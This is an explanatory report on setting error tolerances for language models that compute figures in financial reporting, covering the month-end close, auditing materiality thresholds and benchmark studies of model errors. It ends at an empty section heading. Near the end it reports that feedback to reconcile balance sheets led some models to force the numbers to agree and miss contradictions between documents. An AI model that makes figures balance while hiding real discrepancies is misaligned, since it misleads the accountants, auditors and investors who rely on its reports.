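# Setting error tolerances for language models that compute numbers in financial reporting

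## Where language models compute figures in financial reporting

In financial reporting, a company turns its transaction records into statements of what it owns, owes and earns, which investors, lenders and tax authorities rely on. Much of the work is adding, matching and comparing numbers. Accounting software has long done the routine part by fixed rules, and companies now also give some of the work to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate answers piece by piece. These models can read invoices, write spreadsheet formulas and operate other software, but they sometimes make mistakes. An error tolerance limits how many wrong figures a company will accept from a model and how large the errors may be. A figure is any single number the model prepares for the accounts, such as a subtotal or an account balance.

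### From invoice to published statement

A hypothetical company, called the example company here, earns $40m a year before tax and has just received a $12,000 electricity bill. The bill is a source document, the evidence that a transaction took place. An accountant or a program records it as a journal entry, which names the accounts involved and puts equal amounts on two sides, in this case $12,000 of electricity expense and $12,000 owed to the supplier. The entry goes into the general ledger, the company's full set of accounts, often through a subledger that holds the detail for one kind of item, such as unpaid supplier bills. At the end of the month, the accounting staff list the balance of every account in a trial balance, whose two sides must be equal.

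The two sides of the trial balance can agree even when the balances are wrong, as they would if someone had typed $21,000 on both sides of the electricity entry. Staff look for such mistakes during the month-end close. They reconcile accounts by comparing each ledger balance with a separate record, such as a bank statement, and explaining any difference. They also record accruals, which are costs and income that belong to the month although no invoice has arrived, and build the schedules, or supporting tables, behind each line of the statements. The balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement are prepared from the adjusted balances. According to Gartner, a research and advisory firm, too many organisations still need eight days or more for the close, which helps explain the interest in automating it.

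Language models can be used at almost any of these steps. COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies that publishes a standard framework for internal control, sorts the uses into eight types in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). One of its examples is an agent, a model that carries out a chain of tasks with little human input. The agent pulls the trial balance and subledger data, runs the reconciliations, escalates any mismatches and compiles a package for review. Such products are on sale. In *Agents for financial services*, the AI company Anthropic offers one template that works through the close checklist and prepares journal entries, and another that reconciles general ledger accounts. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it.

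### Who answers for the numbers

The preparer, usually a staff accountant, makes the entry or the schedule. The controller runs the accounting department, reviews the preparers' work and decides when the books can close. The controller reports to the chief financial officer, who in an American public company must certify the reports together with the chief executive under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Many companies also ask managers to sign for their own part of the accounts. The accounting firm EY describes this sub-certification as standard practice.

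Internal and external auditors check the result. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who test whether the company's controls work, and they normally report to the board's audit committee. The external auditor is an independent firm that gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the company reports and what the accounting rules require, whatever its cause.

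A model that prepares a schedule isn't accountable for it as a human preparer would be, so COSO says every such tool should have a named owner with authority to change it and responsibility for what it produces. To assign those owners, a company has to know where it uses models. *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (KPMG, 2026), a paper for controllers, reports that finance executives find it increasingly hard to certify that AI is not materially embedded in their reporting, partly because employees adopt tools without approval. External auditors have begun to ask about AI use, some of them in quarterly attestations. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reported that the American Institute of CPAs now advises auditors to find out, near the start of an audit, how heavily the client's financial reporting depends on AI. Internal auditors also use AI themselves.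 Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reported that 90% of internal audit functions use AI, while 77% included assessments of AI in their audit plans.

How serious a model's error is depends on how people use the output. Crowe's *AI for ICFR*, an article by the accounting firm on internal control over financial reporting, distinguishes AI that only saves staff time from AI whose output management relies on as part of a control. A wrong total in a reconciliation drafted by a model wastes a few minutes if an accountant redoes the sums, but it may reach the financial statements if management treats the reconciliation as its evidence that the balance is right.

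### Writing a number, writing a formula, calling a tool

The kinds of error to expect depend on how the model arrives at the number. Suppose the example company must accrue 45 days of interest on a $6m loan at 5% a year, under a contract that uses a 360-day year. The right answer is $6m × 0.05 × 45/360, or $37,500.

A model can write the answer directly as text, predicting the digits as it predicts words, with no separate program doing the arithmetic. It may swap two digits, skip a row when adding a long column, or give a different answer when someone repeats the request. Any working it shows is also generated text, so a reviewer cannot treat it as a record of a calculation. Microsoft advises against using Excel's COPILOT function, which puts a model's reply into a spreadsheet cell, for numerical calculations or financial reporting. Its documentation recommends ordinary formulas such as SUM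 for tasks that need accuracy or reproducibility. The documentation describes a small model from April 2025, and stronger models make fewer mistakes. However, the function may return different results each time the sheet recalculates, even with a stronger model.

The model can instead write a formula or a short program, which the spreadsheet or the computer then runs. The arithmetic is exact, and the same inputs give the same result every time, but the instructions can still be wrong. A formula that divides by 365 days returns $36,986. Another may stop one row short of the end of a column, or use the wrong sign and turn a refund into a charge. Copying a formula with a wrong sign down 300 rows produces 300 wrong figures from one mistake, which is a systematic error. KPMG reports that early adopters are turning to code-generating tools because auditors can verify and repeat the results. This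 is a real benefit, but a bad formula gives the same wrong answer every month until someone reads it. One correction then fixes all 300 rows.

With access to other systems, a model can also request the loan balance from the ledger and use a calculator for the multiplication. Neither the balance nor the product then depends on the model's own recall or arithmetic, but the request can name the wrong account, subsidiary or date. If the company owed $7m until a repayment last month and the model requests the balance from before the repayment, the calculator returns $43,750, which is correct arithmetic on an outdated balance. If the model then retypes the result into a schedule instead of having a program transfer it, it could again swap digits.

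An agent may use all of these methods in one task. For example, it may read a balance from the ledger, compute a total with a formula, and type that total into a summary. A company that knows only that an AI prepared a schedule therefore has little idea which errors to look for.

### Errors and estimates

The interest accrual has one right answer, and a second person with the same contract and ledger would reach it. Other numbers in the accounts are estimates. A credit loss allowance, for instance, is the part of customers' debts that a company expects never to collect. If customers owe the example company $30m, one accountant may expect 2% to go unpaid and record $600,000, while another expects 2.5% and records $750,000. Both may be able to defend their number, and later losses of $700,000 would not show that either made a mistake.

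An error tolerance applies only to numbers that have a right answer. Estimates have to be judged on their method, data and assumptions, and a count of wrong answers is little help with that. This leaves out a growing area of AI use. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI has moved into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. The tolerance still applies to the arithmetic inside an estimate. A model that calculates 2% of $30m as $660,000 instead of $600,000 has made an error, even if the 2% is uncertain.

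A case in COSO's guidance is hard to classify as either a poor forecast or a plain error. An accounting team used a model to accrue expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier changed from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and recorded no accrual for the month. The team found the gap in its month-end variance analysis, a comparison of actual with expected amounts, but the close took longer and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. An accrual without an invoice is an estimate, but zero was not a sensible estimate because the month's cost was still due.

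Accounting rules classify a difference as an error if it comes from overlooking or misusing facts that the company could have had at the time, and as a change in estimate if it comes from new facts. The missing accrual is therefore an error. If the model had instead accrued $38,000 and the quarterly bill had later shown $40,000 for the month, the classification would depend on whether a notice of the price increase was already in the company's files when the books closed.

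### How often and how large

Suppose the example company's model prepares 2,000 figures with a recorded total of $150m. In one case, a single figure is wrong by $2m. In the other, 200 figures are wrong by $50 each, all in the same direction.

| | One error of $2m | 200 errors of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of figures that are wrong | 0.05% | 10% |
| Total error | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Total error as a share of pre-tax profit | 5% | 0.025% |

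The second model makes 200 times as many errors as the first, but the first misstates more money. A rule that required only 99% of figures to be right would approve the first model, even though its $2m error is as large as the company's overall materiality, the size of misstatement that could influence a reasonable user's decisions. The same rule would reject the second model, whose errors would matter to hardly any reader of the accounts.

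A limit on the total dollar error alone is not enough either. If one figure in ten is wrong, something in the process is faulty, and a fault that produces $50 errors could also produce much larger ones. The average figure in this set is $75,000. If the 200 errors grew to $10,000 each, about 13% of an average figure, they too would add up to $2m. A low total in one month may depend more on which figures the model happened to get wrong than on the quality of its work. A tolerance therefore has to state both how often the model may be wrong and by how much. COSO expects companies to move in this general direction, from a single pass-or-fail measure of an AI system to acceptable error levels on several dimensions, including accuracy.

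### How widely companies use AI for this work

Surveys report high AI use in finance departments, but most ask about AI in general and few isolate the preparation of accounting figures. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders in March 2026, put active use across the finance function at 75%, up from 30% in 2024. KPMG calls the comparison directional because the scope of the question changed between the two surveys. Technology and financial services companies, which are further along than most, made up 58% of the sample, and companies with revenues under $250m did not take part. Gartner (2025) found lower use among 183 finance leaders, with 59% using AI in their finance function in mid-2025, compared with 58% a year earlier and 37% in 2023.

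Most large finance departments probably use AI for something, and a much smaller but growing group probably lets it prepare numbers that enter the accounts. KPMG's definition of AI covers far more than language models, and the 76% it reports for financial planning refers to forecasts and budgets, not published accounts. In its July 2026 paper for controllers, KPMG describes AI as still largely restricted from core statement preparation and journal entry processing because of concerns about governance and auditability. Estimates of how many companies have moved beyond trials differ widely. Gartner estimated that only 4% of finance teams were past the pilot stage, whereas 537 of the 1,013 respondents to KPMG's survey said they were at least scaling up their use of agents. Gartner (2026) also described finance functions as moving AI rapidly into production, even though 63% of them had found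 implementation slower than expected in 2025.

A survey by Workiva provides evidence that AI errors reach readers, though Workiva sells reporting software and so profits when finance departments worry about untraceable numbers. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, published in August 2026, reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, but 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* breaks the 84% down into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were somewhat confident. FM Magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that the confidence question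 concerned AI output in annual reports, and that practitioners were somewhat less trusting, at 76%.

Some press coverage reversed the finding about errors. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that internal audits had caught the mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board. Workiva itself wrote that the errors "reached" them, which means that review had failed. In the survey, 84% of executives expressed confidence in unreviewed output and 26% knew of an error that had escaped. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 10% must be in both groups, because the two figures add up to 110%.

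The 26% is a share of executives, so it cannot serve as an error rate. Workiva did not report how many figures the AI systems prepared, how many were wrong or by how much, and its "AI errors" may include mistakes in wording as well as numbers. Either a mistyped date in a board paper or a $2m misstatement in an annual report would have been enough for an executive to answer yes.

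## How materiality sets the size of error that matters

Accountants use materiality to decide which errors are too large to leave in a set of accounts. An error is material if it could change the decisions of a reasonable person relying on the statements, and auditors express this threshold as amounts of money before they start testing. Those amounts are a good guide to how much undetected error a language model can be allowed to leave in the accounts, but they help much less once someone has found an error.

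### The legal and professional definitions

The American legal test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about facts missing from a document that shareholders received before a vote. The court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. It rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder might find it important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then overwhelm their readers with trivial detail.

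Auditors of American public companies apply the same wording under *AS 2105* (2010), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those audits. The accounting firm Weaver points out in *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?* that the board quotes the court rather than offering its own definition.

Most other countries use international auditing standards or national versions of them. *International Standard on Auditing 320* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2010) treats misstatements as material if they could reasonably be expected, individually or together, to influence users' economic decisions. The auditor considers the needs of users as a group and ignores the special needs of any one reader. IFRS, the accounting rules that companies follow in much of the world, apply almost the same test to information. It is material if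 omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors who rely on the accounts.

The American test is slightly harder to meet because it requires that something would probably matter to an investor, while the international test requires only that it could. None of the definitions contains a number. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, rejected a numerical standard in 1980, reasoning that only people with all the facts can judge what is material. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on that decision in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is still the main American guidance on materiality. Banks use the word differently when they call a model material, meaning roughly that a lot depends on it.

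### From profit to a trivial amount

Auditors still need a number, because they have to decide how much to test. The PCAOB therefore requires them to express the materiality level as a specified amount. They usually take a percentage of a benchmark such as profit before tax, revenue, total expenses or net assets. The choice of benchmark depends on what readers of the financial statements look at. Profit before tax is common for a for-profit company, but lenders to a business financed entirely by debt may care more about its assets than its profit.

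The IAASB's examples of overall materiality are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, though it says higher or lower percentages may suit the circumstances. The current UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), keeps both examples. In 1980, the FASB in the United States cited a study that suggested 5% to 10% of net income was widely used. The example company earns $40m before tax, so 5% gives overall materiality of $2.0m. If it pays tax at 25%, its net income is $30m, and 5% to 10% of that is $1.5m to $3.0m.

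A threshold set as a percentage of profit rises and falls with profit. If a factory closure cut the example company's profit to $8m for one year, the 5% threshold would be $400,000, and a $500,000 error that would have been below the threshold the year before would now exceed it. The IAASB lets the auditor use a normal year's profit in such cases. Managers often argue that profit was unusually low when they defend an error larger than 5% of earnings, but this is not always convincing.

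Some items need a lower limit than the accounts as a whole. Readers may care about small errors in directors' pay, dealings with related parties, or research costs at a drug company. The example company's auditor might set a limit of $200,000 for directors' pay, and a model that prepares those figures would need a tighter tolerance than one that prepares the office supplies expense.

An auditor who looked only for single errors of $2.0m, the example company's overall materiality, could miss three errors of $800,000 each, which together come to $2.4m. International standards therefore require auditors to set a lower amount, performance materiality, which also helps determine how many items they test. The FRC describes the purpose of performance materiality as reducing aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed overall materiality. The example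 company's auditor sets it at 75% of $2.0m, or $1.5m, which leaves a margin of $500,000.

The international standard gives no percentage for performance materiality. Audit firms commonly choose between 50% and 75%, using the lower end for new clients and those with a history of errors. At 50%, the example company's amount would be $1.0m. The IAASB treats the choice as a judgement that depends on how well the auditor knows the company and what misstatements earlier audits found. An auditor may therefore choose a lower amount for a company that uses a new model for much of its close, at least until the model has a track record.

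American and international standards use the term "tolerable misstatement" differently. Under the PCAOB's AS 2105, the auditor sets tolerable misstatement for each account or disclosure, low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material total. The PCAOB has no separate term for performance materiality. International standards use both terms, and reserve tolerable misstatement for the most error an auditor can accept in one set of items tested by sampling, which may be equal to or lower than performance materiality. The American standard for private companies once used tolerable misstatement for the planning amount but switched to performance materiality, according to *Clarified auditing standards*, a summary by Colombia's institute of public accountants (INCP). A company that asks its auditor for "the tolerable misstatement" should check which amount it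 is getting.

The smallest amount in the chain is the clearly trivial threshold, below which auditors need not keep a list of misstatements. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), on evaluating audit results, and its international counterpart, ISA 450, require auditors to accumulate all other misstatements. The PCAOB warns that "clearly trivial" does not mean "not material". Clearly trivial matters are of a smaller order of magnitude than material ones and are inconsequential, alone or together, by any measure of size, nature or circumstances. If there is doubt about whether a matter is clearly trivial, it does not qualify. Firms commonly set the threshold at up to 5% of overall materiality, which is $100,000 for the example company.

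| Threshold | Calculation | Example company | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of $40m | $2.0m | Judging the statements as a whole |
| Performance materiality | 75% of $2.0m | $1.5m | Planning the work, with a margin for errors nobody finds |
| Tolerable misstatement | Performance materiality or less | Up to $1.5m | Testing one account or set of figures |
| Clearly trivial threshold | 5% of $2.0m | $100,000 | Deciding which errors to list |

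Twenty errors of just under $100,000, all in the same direction, come to almost $2.0m. A $100,000 threshold is safe only while errors are few or partly cancel out, and a model's systematic errors may be numerous and all in the same direction. Suppose the model puts the wrong sign on 300 refunds of $5,000. Each row is wrong by $10,000, far below the threshold, but the total error is $3.0m. An auditor cannot dismiss those rows as trivial, because together they are consequential. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to assume that an error is an isolated occurrence. When they add up misstatements, they must include their best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts they tested, which will often be more than the errors they found.

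The PCAOB's staff issued new guidance on this threshold in December 2026. Jha (2026) reported in *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements* that some misstatements above an auditor's numerical cut-off may still be clearly trivial, depending on their size, nature and circumstances. The guidance leaves the standards and the definition unchanged. An error of $120,000 in the split between two similar expense lines might now stay off the example company's list, but the same amount missing from directors' pay could hardly be left off.

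### Why 5% is only a starting point

Bulletin 99 opens with a company whose errors overstate net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Its managers and auditor conclude that they can leave the errors uncorrected because no item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC's staff disagreed, writing that a percentage can be a first step but that exclusive reliance on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law."

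The bulletin sets out the views of SEC staff and is not a Commission rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts at an SEC advisory committee meeting, including the former chief accountant behind the bulletin, thought it had held up well after 25 years. SEC officials were still reminding companies that materiality analysis is not only about numbers.

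A small error can be material if it hides a change in the trend of earnings or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, or affects a part of the business that management has called important. It can also be material if it keeps the company in compliance with a loan agreement or regulation, earns managers a bonus, or conceals an unlawful transaction. The staff do not regard this list as complete. For example, managers who expect the share price to react strongly to an error should take that into account.

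Suppose a lender requires the example company to earn at least $39.9m before tax. The model omits a $150,000 accrual, so the company reports $40.0m instead of $39.85m. The error is about 0.4% of profit and 7.5% of overall materiality, yet it hides a breach that might allow the lender to demand early repayment.

Tests that look for large errors will not reliably find a small error that is material because of its circumstances. The PCAOB accepts that auditors ordinarily cannot design procedures to detect misstatements that are material only for this reason. But the company knows its own loan terms, bonus targets and forecasts, so it can have a person check the figures that determine whether it meets them, however low the model's error rate is.

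The SEC's staff also consider whether the misstated item can be measured precisely or is an estimate and, if it is an estimate, how imprecise it has to be. A difference that is trivial in the expected cost of a lawsuit may be material in the amount owed to suppliers. An error tolerance for a model's arithmetic covers figures that have a right answer, so the stricter standard applies to them.

Estimates get more leeway because, when the evidence supports a range, the PCAOB counts as misstatement only the difference between the recorded amount and the nearest reasonable amount. The example company's credit loss allowance could reasonably be anywhere from $600,000 to $750,000, so an allowance of $900,000 would be overstated by $150,000. This leeway can hide a model's mistakes. If a model calculates 2% of $30 million as $660,000 instead of $600,000, the result still falls inside the range, and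 an auditor who looks only at the amount may see nothing wrong.

### Errors in opposite directions

Suppose the example company's model counts both a $3.0m sale and $3.0m of supplier bills twice. Profit is still $40m, but revenue and expenses are each $3.0m too high. In Bulletin 99, the SEC's staff discussed almost the same case and wrote that a material overstatement of revenue makes the statements misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves earnings unchanged. Managers and auditors must therefore consider each misstatement separately before they look at the combined effect.

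When no single error is material, the auditor adds up the errors that affect each subtotal and total, and overstatements and understatements can still offset each other in that sum. The staff ask for particular care when an error in an estimate offsets an error in a precisely measurable item, because the estimate makes the sum imprecise too. The PCAOB also lists large offsetting errors among the factors that auditors should weigh when deciding whether the uncorrected errors are material.

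A company that measures its model by average error would miss large errors that offset each other. In one month, the model might overstate ten figures by $240,000 each and understate ten others by $235,000 each. The net error is $50,000, which is below the clearly trivial threshold, but the errors total $4.75m when their direction is ignored. A test report should give both totals and show which lines of the accounts the errors affect.

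### Errors carried over from earlier years

A small error that recurs every year can build up on the balance sheet. Companies have used two methods to measure such errors. The rollover method counts only the error that arose in this year's income statement. The iron curtain method counts all the error in the closing balance sheet, whichever year it arose. The SEC staff told companies in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) to use both methods and to correct the accounts if either result is material.

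Suppose the example company's model uses a formula that accrues $500,000 too much for bonuses every year, and nobody removes the excess. Overall materiality stays at $2.0m.

| Year | Error by the rollover method | Error by the iron curtain method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| 2 | $0.5m | $1.0m |
| 3 | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| 4 | $0.5m | $2.0m |
| 5 | $0.5m | $2.5m |

The error never exceeds a quarter of overall materiality under the rollover method, so the company could leave it uncorrected indefinitely. Under the iron curtain method, the error reaches the threshold in year 4.

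If the company finds the fault only in year 5, removing the $2.5m liability would reduce that year's expenses by $2.5m. Only $500,000 of that reduction belongs to year 5. The other $2.0m, which equals overall materiality, would inflate the year's profit. When that effect is material, the SEC's staff expect the company to correct the earlier years' figures, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. The company can show the corrected figures the next time it publishes those years, and does not have to amend reports it has already filed.

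The iron curtain method sometimes gives the smaller result. In another of the staff's cases, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales in the previous year and $50 of next year's sales in this one. Its closing balance sheet is wrong by $50, which is the iron curtain result. Its revenue for the year is too low by $60, because it lost $110 at the start of the year and gained $50 at the end.

These cases show that any tolerance applied to one period at a time can miss errors that build up across periods. An annual count would record the bonus accrual as one wrong figure each year, with the same $500,000 error, and would never show the $2.5m total. A company that uses models for recurring entries therefore has to test the closing balances as well as the new entries.

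### Whether a company can adopt materiality as its tolerance

The simplest tolerance would be the auditor's own amounts. The example company would accept the model's work as long as its total errors were less than $1.5m, or perhaps $2.0m.

An audit gives reasonable assurance, not a promise that the accounts contain no errors. The auditor reduces the risk of approving materially misstated accounts to a low level. The IAASB allows auditors to assume that readers know this and understand the uncertainty in estimates. If readers can accept some undetected error from people, it is hard to see why they should not accept the same amount from a model.

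People make such errors. The SEC's staff treat clerical mistakes and missed supplier invoices as a normal part of closing the books, and some larger mistakes get past both the company and its auditor. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, reported that restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, fell by almost a fifth in 2025. Restatements include only the errors that someone found, so they don't measure how often people are wrong, but they show that human preparers and reviewers don't catch every error before publication. Demanding zero errors from the model would mean redoing all 2,000 of its figures by hand, so the company would save little by using it. The people redoing the work would also make mistakes.

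The argument weakens once someone has found an error. Materiality is a way to evaluate misstatements, and it gives no general permission to leave them in the accounts. AS 2810 requires auditors to tell management about accumulated misstatements in time for it to correct them. ISA 450 requires auditors to ask management for the corrections and, if it refuses, to find out why. The PCAOB treats it as a form of bias when managers make the corrections that raise profit but not the ones that lower it.

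A deliberate misstatement is worse, even if it is small. The SEC's staff wrote that a company may not make intentional misstatements just because they are immaterial, and that investors would care if managers routinely adjusted earnings by amounts just under the materiality threshold. Publishing the threshold may make this more tempting. UK auditors must disclose the threshold they used for each client, and a report in Accounting Today suggested that this could be encouraging some businesses to manipulate their earnings. A finance department that knows nobody will question $1.5m of model error could be tempted in the same way.

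American public companies also have a legal duty that does not depend on materiality. The Securities Exchange Act requires them to keep books and records that accurately reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail", and to maintain adequate internal accounting controls. A company can therefore violate the Act by recording immaterial items inaccurately. Reasonable detail means the level that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Congress added this definition in 1988, partly to make clear that it did not expect unrealistic precision. Criminal liability is limited to people who knowingly falsify records, evade the controls or fail to implement them.

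A prudent official would probably not worry about 200 errors of $50, which total only 0.5% of the example company's overall materiality, but might be unhappy with a ledger in which one figure in ten is wrong, and would want to know why.

The duty does not require a company to correct every error. The SEC's staff consider how significant an error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rule is. On cost, they quote Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, who said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." Insignificant errors from recurring processes generally do not make the books inaccurate in the legal sense. The staff say in a footnote that a company need not always correct a minor error from the normal closing of the books, even if managers know about it.

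By these standards, the company might reasonably leave some of the model's errors in place. Tracing 200 unrelated $50 differences back to their invoices could take someone a week and would hardly change the accounts. But correcting the bonus formula takes a few minutes and the accounting rule is clear, so the company would struggle to defend leaving it uncorrected even in year 1, when the error is only a quarter of overall materiality.

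Auditors set these thresholds to plan their own work and must reconsider them when circumstances change. If the example company's profit turned out to be $30m instead of $40m, the same percentages would reduce overall materiality to $1.5m and performance materiality to $1.125m. The auditor might make that change near the end of the year, after the model had prepared most of its figures.

The amounts also have to cover every misstatement in the accounts, including human errors, unreasonable estimates and mistakes in figures produced without the model. If the model's errors alone came to $1.5m, other misstatements could add only $500,000 before the total reached overall materiality. The auditor set that $500,000 aside for errors that the audit might miss, so the company should not plan to use it.

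A company can still use materiality to set a ceiling on the total error that remains in the model's figures after all checks and review. For the example company, that ceiling has to be below $1.5m, because the model prepares only part of the accounts. But materiality doesn't determine how to treat a known error. If a reviewer finds that the model has overstated an accrual by $30,000, which is well under every threshold in the table, the reviewer still has to find out what caused the error, whether the same fault affected other figures, and whether there is any good reason not to correct it.

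## What language models get wrong in tables and ledgers

The cause of a wrong figure determines how many others are likely to be wrong. Two swapped digits make a single figure wrong, while a misread instruction can affect everything that depends on it. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, which test models on tasks with known answers, suggest that the typical mistake has changed. Older models often miscounted rows or added them up wrongly. The strongest models of 2026 seldom do, but they still choose the wrong number to calculate with or the wrong account to post it to.

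### Six kinds of wrong figure

A model can take a number from the wrong cell or period, or report one measure in place of another. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a ten-year financial model of a company and answer 130 questions about it. The correct answer to one question, on the cash-flow movement in share capital, was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance of 933.6 million instead.

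A model can also get the unit or the sign wrong. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid numbers in the annual reports of large American companies and asked models to restore them from the tables. Models often wrote "$150" where the report had "$150 million". Correcting these unit errors alone would have raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, from 37.0% to 57.7%. In the study by Poeltl and colleagues, an agent got the sign wrong when it booked a payroll-tax payment as money coming in.

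Models leave things out, especially when there is a lot to work through. One agent built a loan schedule with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46, omitting the last one. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, 480 sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and counted 1,033 missing journal entries but only 202 arithmetic slips. In the paper's example of an arithmetic slip, a model reports current assets of $48,500 although its own entries imply $51,300.

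A model can also do the arithmetic correctly but use the wrong accounting basis. In one of the reports that Zhang and colleagues used, a property fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1m for a shopping centre. A mortgage of almost $40m covered most of the price, so the fund's investment was 90% of the remainder, or $20.2m. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had both been given the table showing the mortgage, but they calculated the investment as 90% of the full price, or $55.9m.

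A model can reach a correct intermediate result and then discard it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 worked out a correct allocation, then rescaled the weights and replaced it with a wrong one. A reviewer who stopped checking at the correct allocation would miss the error.

### Larger tables and longer calculations

Models make more mistakes as tables grow and calculations lengthen, at least when they read the table as text and don't run code. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on about 500 questions each, using 24 synthetic spreadsheets with the layouts of real private equity portfolios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did best with 82.4% correct, followed by GPT-5.2 with 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 80.2%. The last two used extended reasoning, in which the model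 works through a problem before answering. Without it, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%. All three companies have since released newer models.

| Task | Three best configurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a single value | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Find a sum, average or highest value | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Count the companies in each fund | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Calculate a median ratio for all funds | 33.3% | 19.6% |

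The average score was 86.2% on the easiest spreadsheet, which had about 59 companies, and 48.6% on the largest, which had 152 companies in eight funds. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both dropped to 55% on the largest one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%.

Size explains only part of this. The average score was 56.8% on a spreadsheet with 34 companies and 70.7% on one with 114. Unusual layouts also cause errors, and Ravnik and colleagues made the layouts harder to read by converting the spreadsheets to plain text, which removed the bold type, colours and borders that show a human reader where a subtotal is or where one fund ends and the next begins.

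The evidence on how the number of steps affects accuracy is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, restored 96.2% of the numbers that it could copy from one cell and 81.8% of those that combined two measures. It restored three of the eight numbers (37.5%) that required three or more measures or several steps. In a second, much larger set, it restored eight of the ten numbers of this kind. Longer calculations were harder in both sets, but eight and ten numbers are too few to base a tolerance on.

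Ravnik and colleagues suggest letting the model read the values and a program do the calculations. When they asked for the purchase value of a single company, four of the five best configurations got every answer right. They did not test this combination, and they warn that it depends on the model first finding out which companies, funds and columns exist, a step in which even the best models made mistakes.

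### Correct entries, wrong totals

Tumpati and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when a program does the arithmetic. They gave six models an opening trial balance and a set of synthetic business documents, and asked for the journal entries and the final balance sheet. They scored both the balance sheet the model wrote and the one a program produced by posting the model's entries to the ledger. An answer counted as right only if every section was correct to the cent.

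| Model | Right when the model wrote the balance sheet | Right when a program computed it from the entries | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

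DeepSeek Chat wrote about 32 correct balance sheets out of 480, but a program that only added up the model's entries produced about 227. The models tested were not the strongest available in June 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, cheap members of their families, and GPT-5 was ten months old and ran at a low reasoning setting.

Grok 4.3's balance sheets mostly matched its entries, but it submitted only 40% of the entries it should have. A company that checks only whether the totals match the entries would not notice the missing 60%.

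On a smaller group of 143 document sets, Tumpati and colleagues also had the program show the model how far each section of its balance sheet was from what its entries implied. The program did not reveal the right answer, and the model had one chance to revise. The share of exactly right balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three model families they tested this way.

The feedback also made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse at identifying contradictions between documents. These appeared in 23 of the 143 sets, for example where a customer's tax exemption certificate had expired but the invoice still charged no tax. The right response was to name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 12 fewer of the 23 contradictions, a drop of 52 percentage points. Qwen 3 235B identified four fewer and Gemini 3 Flash three fewer, which could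 be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushes a model to make the numbers agree when it should question the documents. An accounting department could create the same pressure by sending a reconciliation back to a model until it balances.

A correct entry may also cite the wrong documents. Gemini 3 Flash did this in about half of the entries where it had the right accounts and the right amount. Stronger instructions to cite carefully made almost no difference, but removing the irrelevant documents cut the mismatch rate by 26 percentage points. A reviewer who tries to trace one of these entries to its invoice may find the wrong document.

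### Month-end tasks with files and software

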